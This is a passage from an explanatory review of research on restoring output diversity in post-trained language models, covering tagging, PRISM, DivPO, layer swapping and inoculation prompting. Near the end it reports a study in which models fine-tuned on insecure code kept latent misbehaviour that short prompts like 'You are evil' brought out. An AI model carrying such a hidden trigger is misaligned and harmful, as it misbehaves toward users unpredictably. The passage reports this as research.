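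Springer and colleagues trained three models from scratch. The table shows the entropy of the story labels, averaged over the eight attributes.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the lost entropy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The tagged models' average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT. Their stories were also more varied at the same judged quality.

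The method requires tagging the pretraining text and training a new model on it. Adding tags only during fine-tuning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's entropy to 7.06, achieving about 40% of the full method's gain. None of the three models went through preference training afterwards. If a reward model scored whole replies and training adjusted the tags too, the choice of tags could narrow just as answers do.

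*PRISM* trains a model on several different good answers to each request while adding random noise to the internal representation of certain formatting tokens. The model learns to vary its answer with the noise. With Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts, PRISM raised diversity from 30.2 to 41.4 and quality from 36.1 to 51.0. Ordinary SFT on stories also raised quality, to 43.7, but barely changed diversity. Turning the noise off after training lowered PRISM's diversity to 37.7 and its quality to 45.4. A user can get different stories by drawing new noise, but can't tell which noise would produce a particular story.

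### Training a model to match the prompt

A developer can also leave the modes unlabelled and train the model to follow whatever distribution the prompt implies. For instance, a set of one person's past ratings implies how that person will rate the next item. Base models are good at continuing such patterns, but instruction tuning tends to weaken this ability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains a model on a broad collection of such tasks and then tests it on tasks from other sources.

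On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models assigned more probability to the actual answers than their base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was better in three, worse in two and about the same in ten. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons. They were the best calibrated in 9 of 15 cases, meaning their probabilities came closest to how often the answers were right. In all ten cases with Gemma and Qwen, the ordinary instruction-tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model.

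The method therefore mostly preserves an ability that the base model already had. This is useful for simulated surveys, where the goal is to match a known spread of answers. It is less clearly useful for fiction, because a model can predict the answers people gave without writing better ones.

### Preferring the rare answer among the good ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which pairs the model learns from. It samples a pool of answers and uses reward to separate the good from the bad. Each pair has a rare good answer as the preferred one and a common bad answer as the rejected one.

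Suppose a pool contains five police report jokes scoring 0.9, one gap-year joke scoring 0.8 and two copies of a muddled pun scoring 0.3. Pairing the best answer with the worst would reinforce the police report jokes. With a threshold of 0.6, DivPO instead reinforces the gap-year joke and rejects the pun. The police report jokes aren't preferred because they are more common than the gap-year joke, and they aren't rejected because they score above the threshold, so training stops promoting them without directly suppressing them.

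DivPO worked both with pairs collected in advance and with pairs sampled during training. Sampling during training usually carries a greater risk of collapse, because a model that has become repetitive is then trained on its own repetitive outputs.

*Forty Shades of Blue* tests DivPO as a baseline, which provides an outside check, though by a team with a competing method. Without reasoning, DivPO raised Qwen3-8B's average difference in meaning across four tests from 0.16 to 0.27. Quality rose slightly on NoveltyBench and fell slightly on HypoBench and PreScience. Another method, DARLING, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. One version raised the difference on PreScience from 0.16 to 0.54 but lowered quality from 4.25 to 2.33.

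DivPO, MARA and MoDA all use a reward to decide which answers are good enough. If a reward model has learned raters' typicality bias, it may score the gap-year joke below the threshold, and the method will never promote that joke.

### Putting pretrained layers back

Post-training changes the weights in every layer of a language model. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace a block of consecutive layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from its base model. The swap requires no training, and the hybrid takes no more compute to run.

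To choose the block, they use 40 requests such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". Quality is the total probability of the valid answers, and diversity is the entropy among them, so one calculation gives both without sampling. They test every possible block, which takes an hour or less on one graphics processor, and keep the most diverse hybrid that has at least 90% of the post-trained model's quality. The search restored 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. In general, restoring more layers made the choices more even but also produced more invalid answers.

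Zhang, Wang and Soh report that the same hybrids also gave substantially more varied answers in creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics, with quality still high. These answers were much longer than the random digits and letters used to choose the block.

The result doesn't settle whether post-training erases the lost modes, because the restored layers come from the base model and could have brought the missing knowledge back. For Llama, however, 26 of the 32 layers kept their post-trained weights and could still support varied answers, which suggests the damage was limited. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where more than half of the layers came from the base model. The results from verbalized sampling remain more direct evidence that some modes survive.

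Only someone with both sets of weights can use the method. That includes the developer of a commercial model, but not its customers.

### Wording used only during training

The wording of training prompts affects which answers the model produces, and so which behaviour reinforcement learning can strengthen. If a hint raises the rate of an unusual proof from 0.1% to 30%, the share of eight-attempt groups that contain one rises from under 1% to about 94%. MoDA's roles similarly raise the rate of answers that the default prompt rarely produces. But after training, the model may give the unusual proof only when the hint is present.

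Inoculation prompting makes use of that limitation. When a model would learn both a wanted and an unwanted trait from the same training data, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. This can work because the model has little to learn from examples of what it already does when prompted. Suppose the unwanted trait is brevity. If the model would write a brief answer 5% of the time by default, learning from a brief example involves a loss of about −ln 0.05 = 3.0. If the prompt asks for brevity and the model already complies 90% of the time, the loss is about 0.1.

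*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tests this in a small experiment with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. The training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. If an instruction draws out more of a trait than the training signal favours, training can make the model show less of that trait by default.

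*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), another paper with the same main title, shows that the trait doesn't disappear. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained models on such code with a system prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the models behaved normally with no system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought out the bad behaviour. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it out to some extent.

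That is a serious weakness when the behaviour is harmful, because an innocent prompt can set it off. But the same property could be useful against mode collapse. A developer whose fine-tuning examples all came from one model could add an instruction to write in that model's style, then remove it after training. If inoculation works for style as it did for brevity, the default would stay broader and the narrow style would remain available on request. This use would need its own test, because the experiment with playful and brief answers measured only those two traits, not the range of answers.
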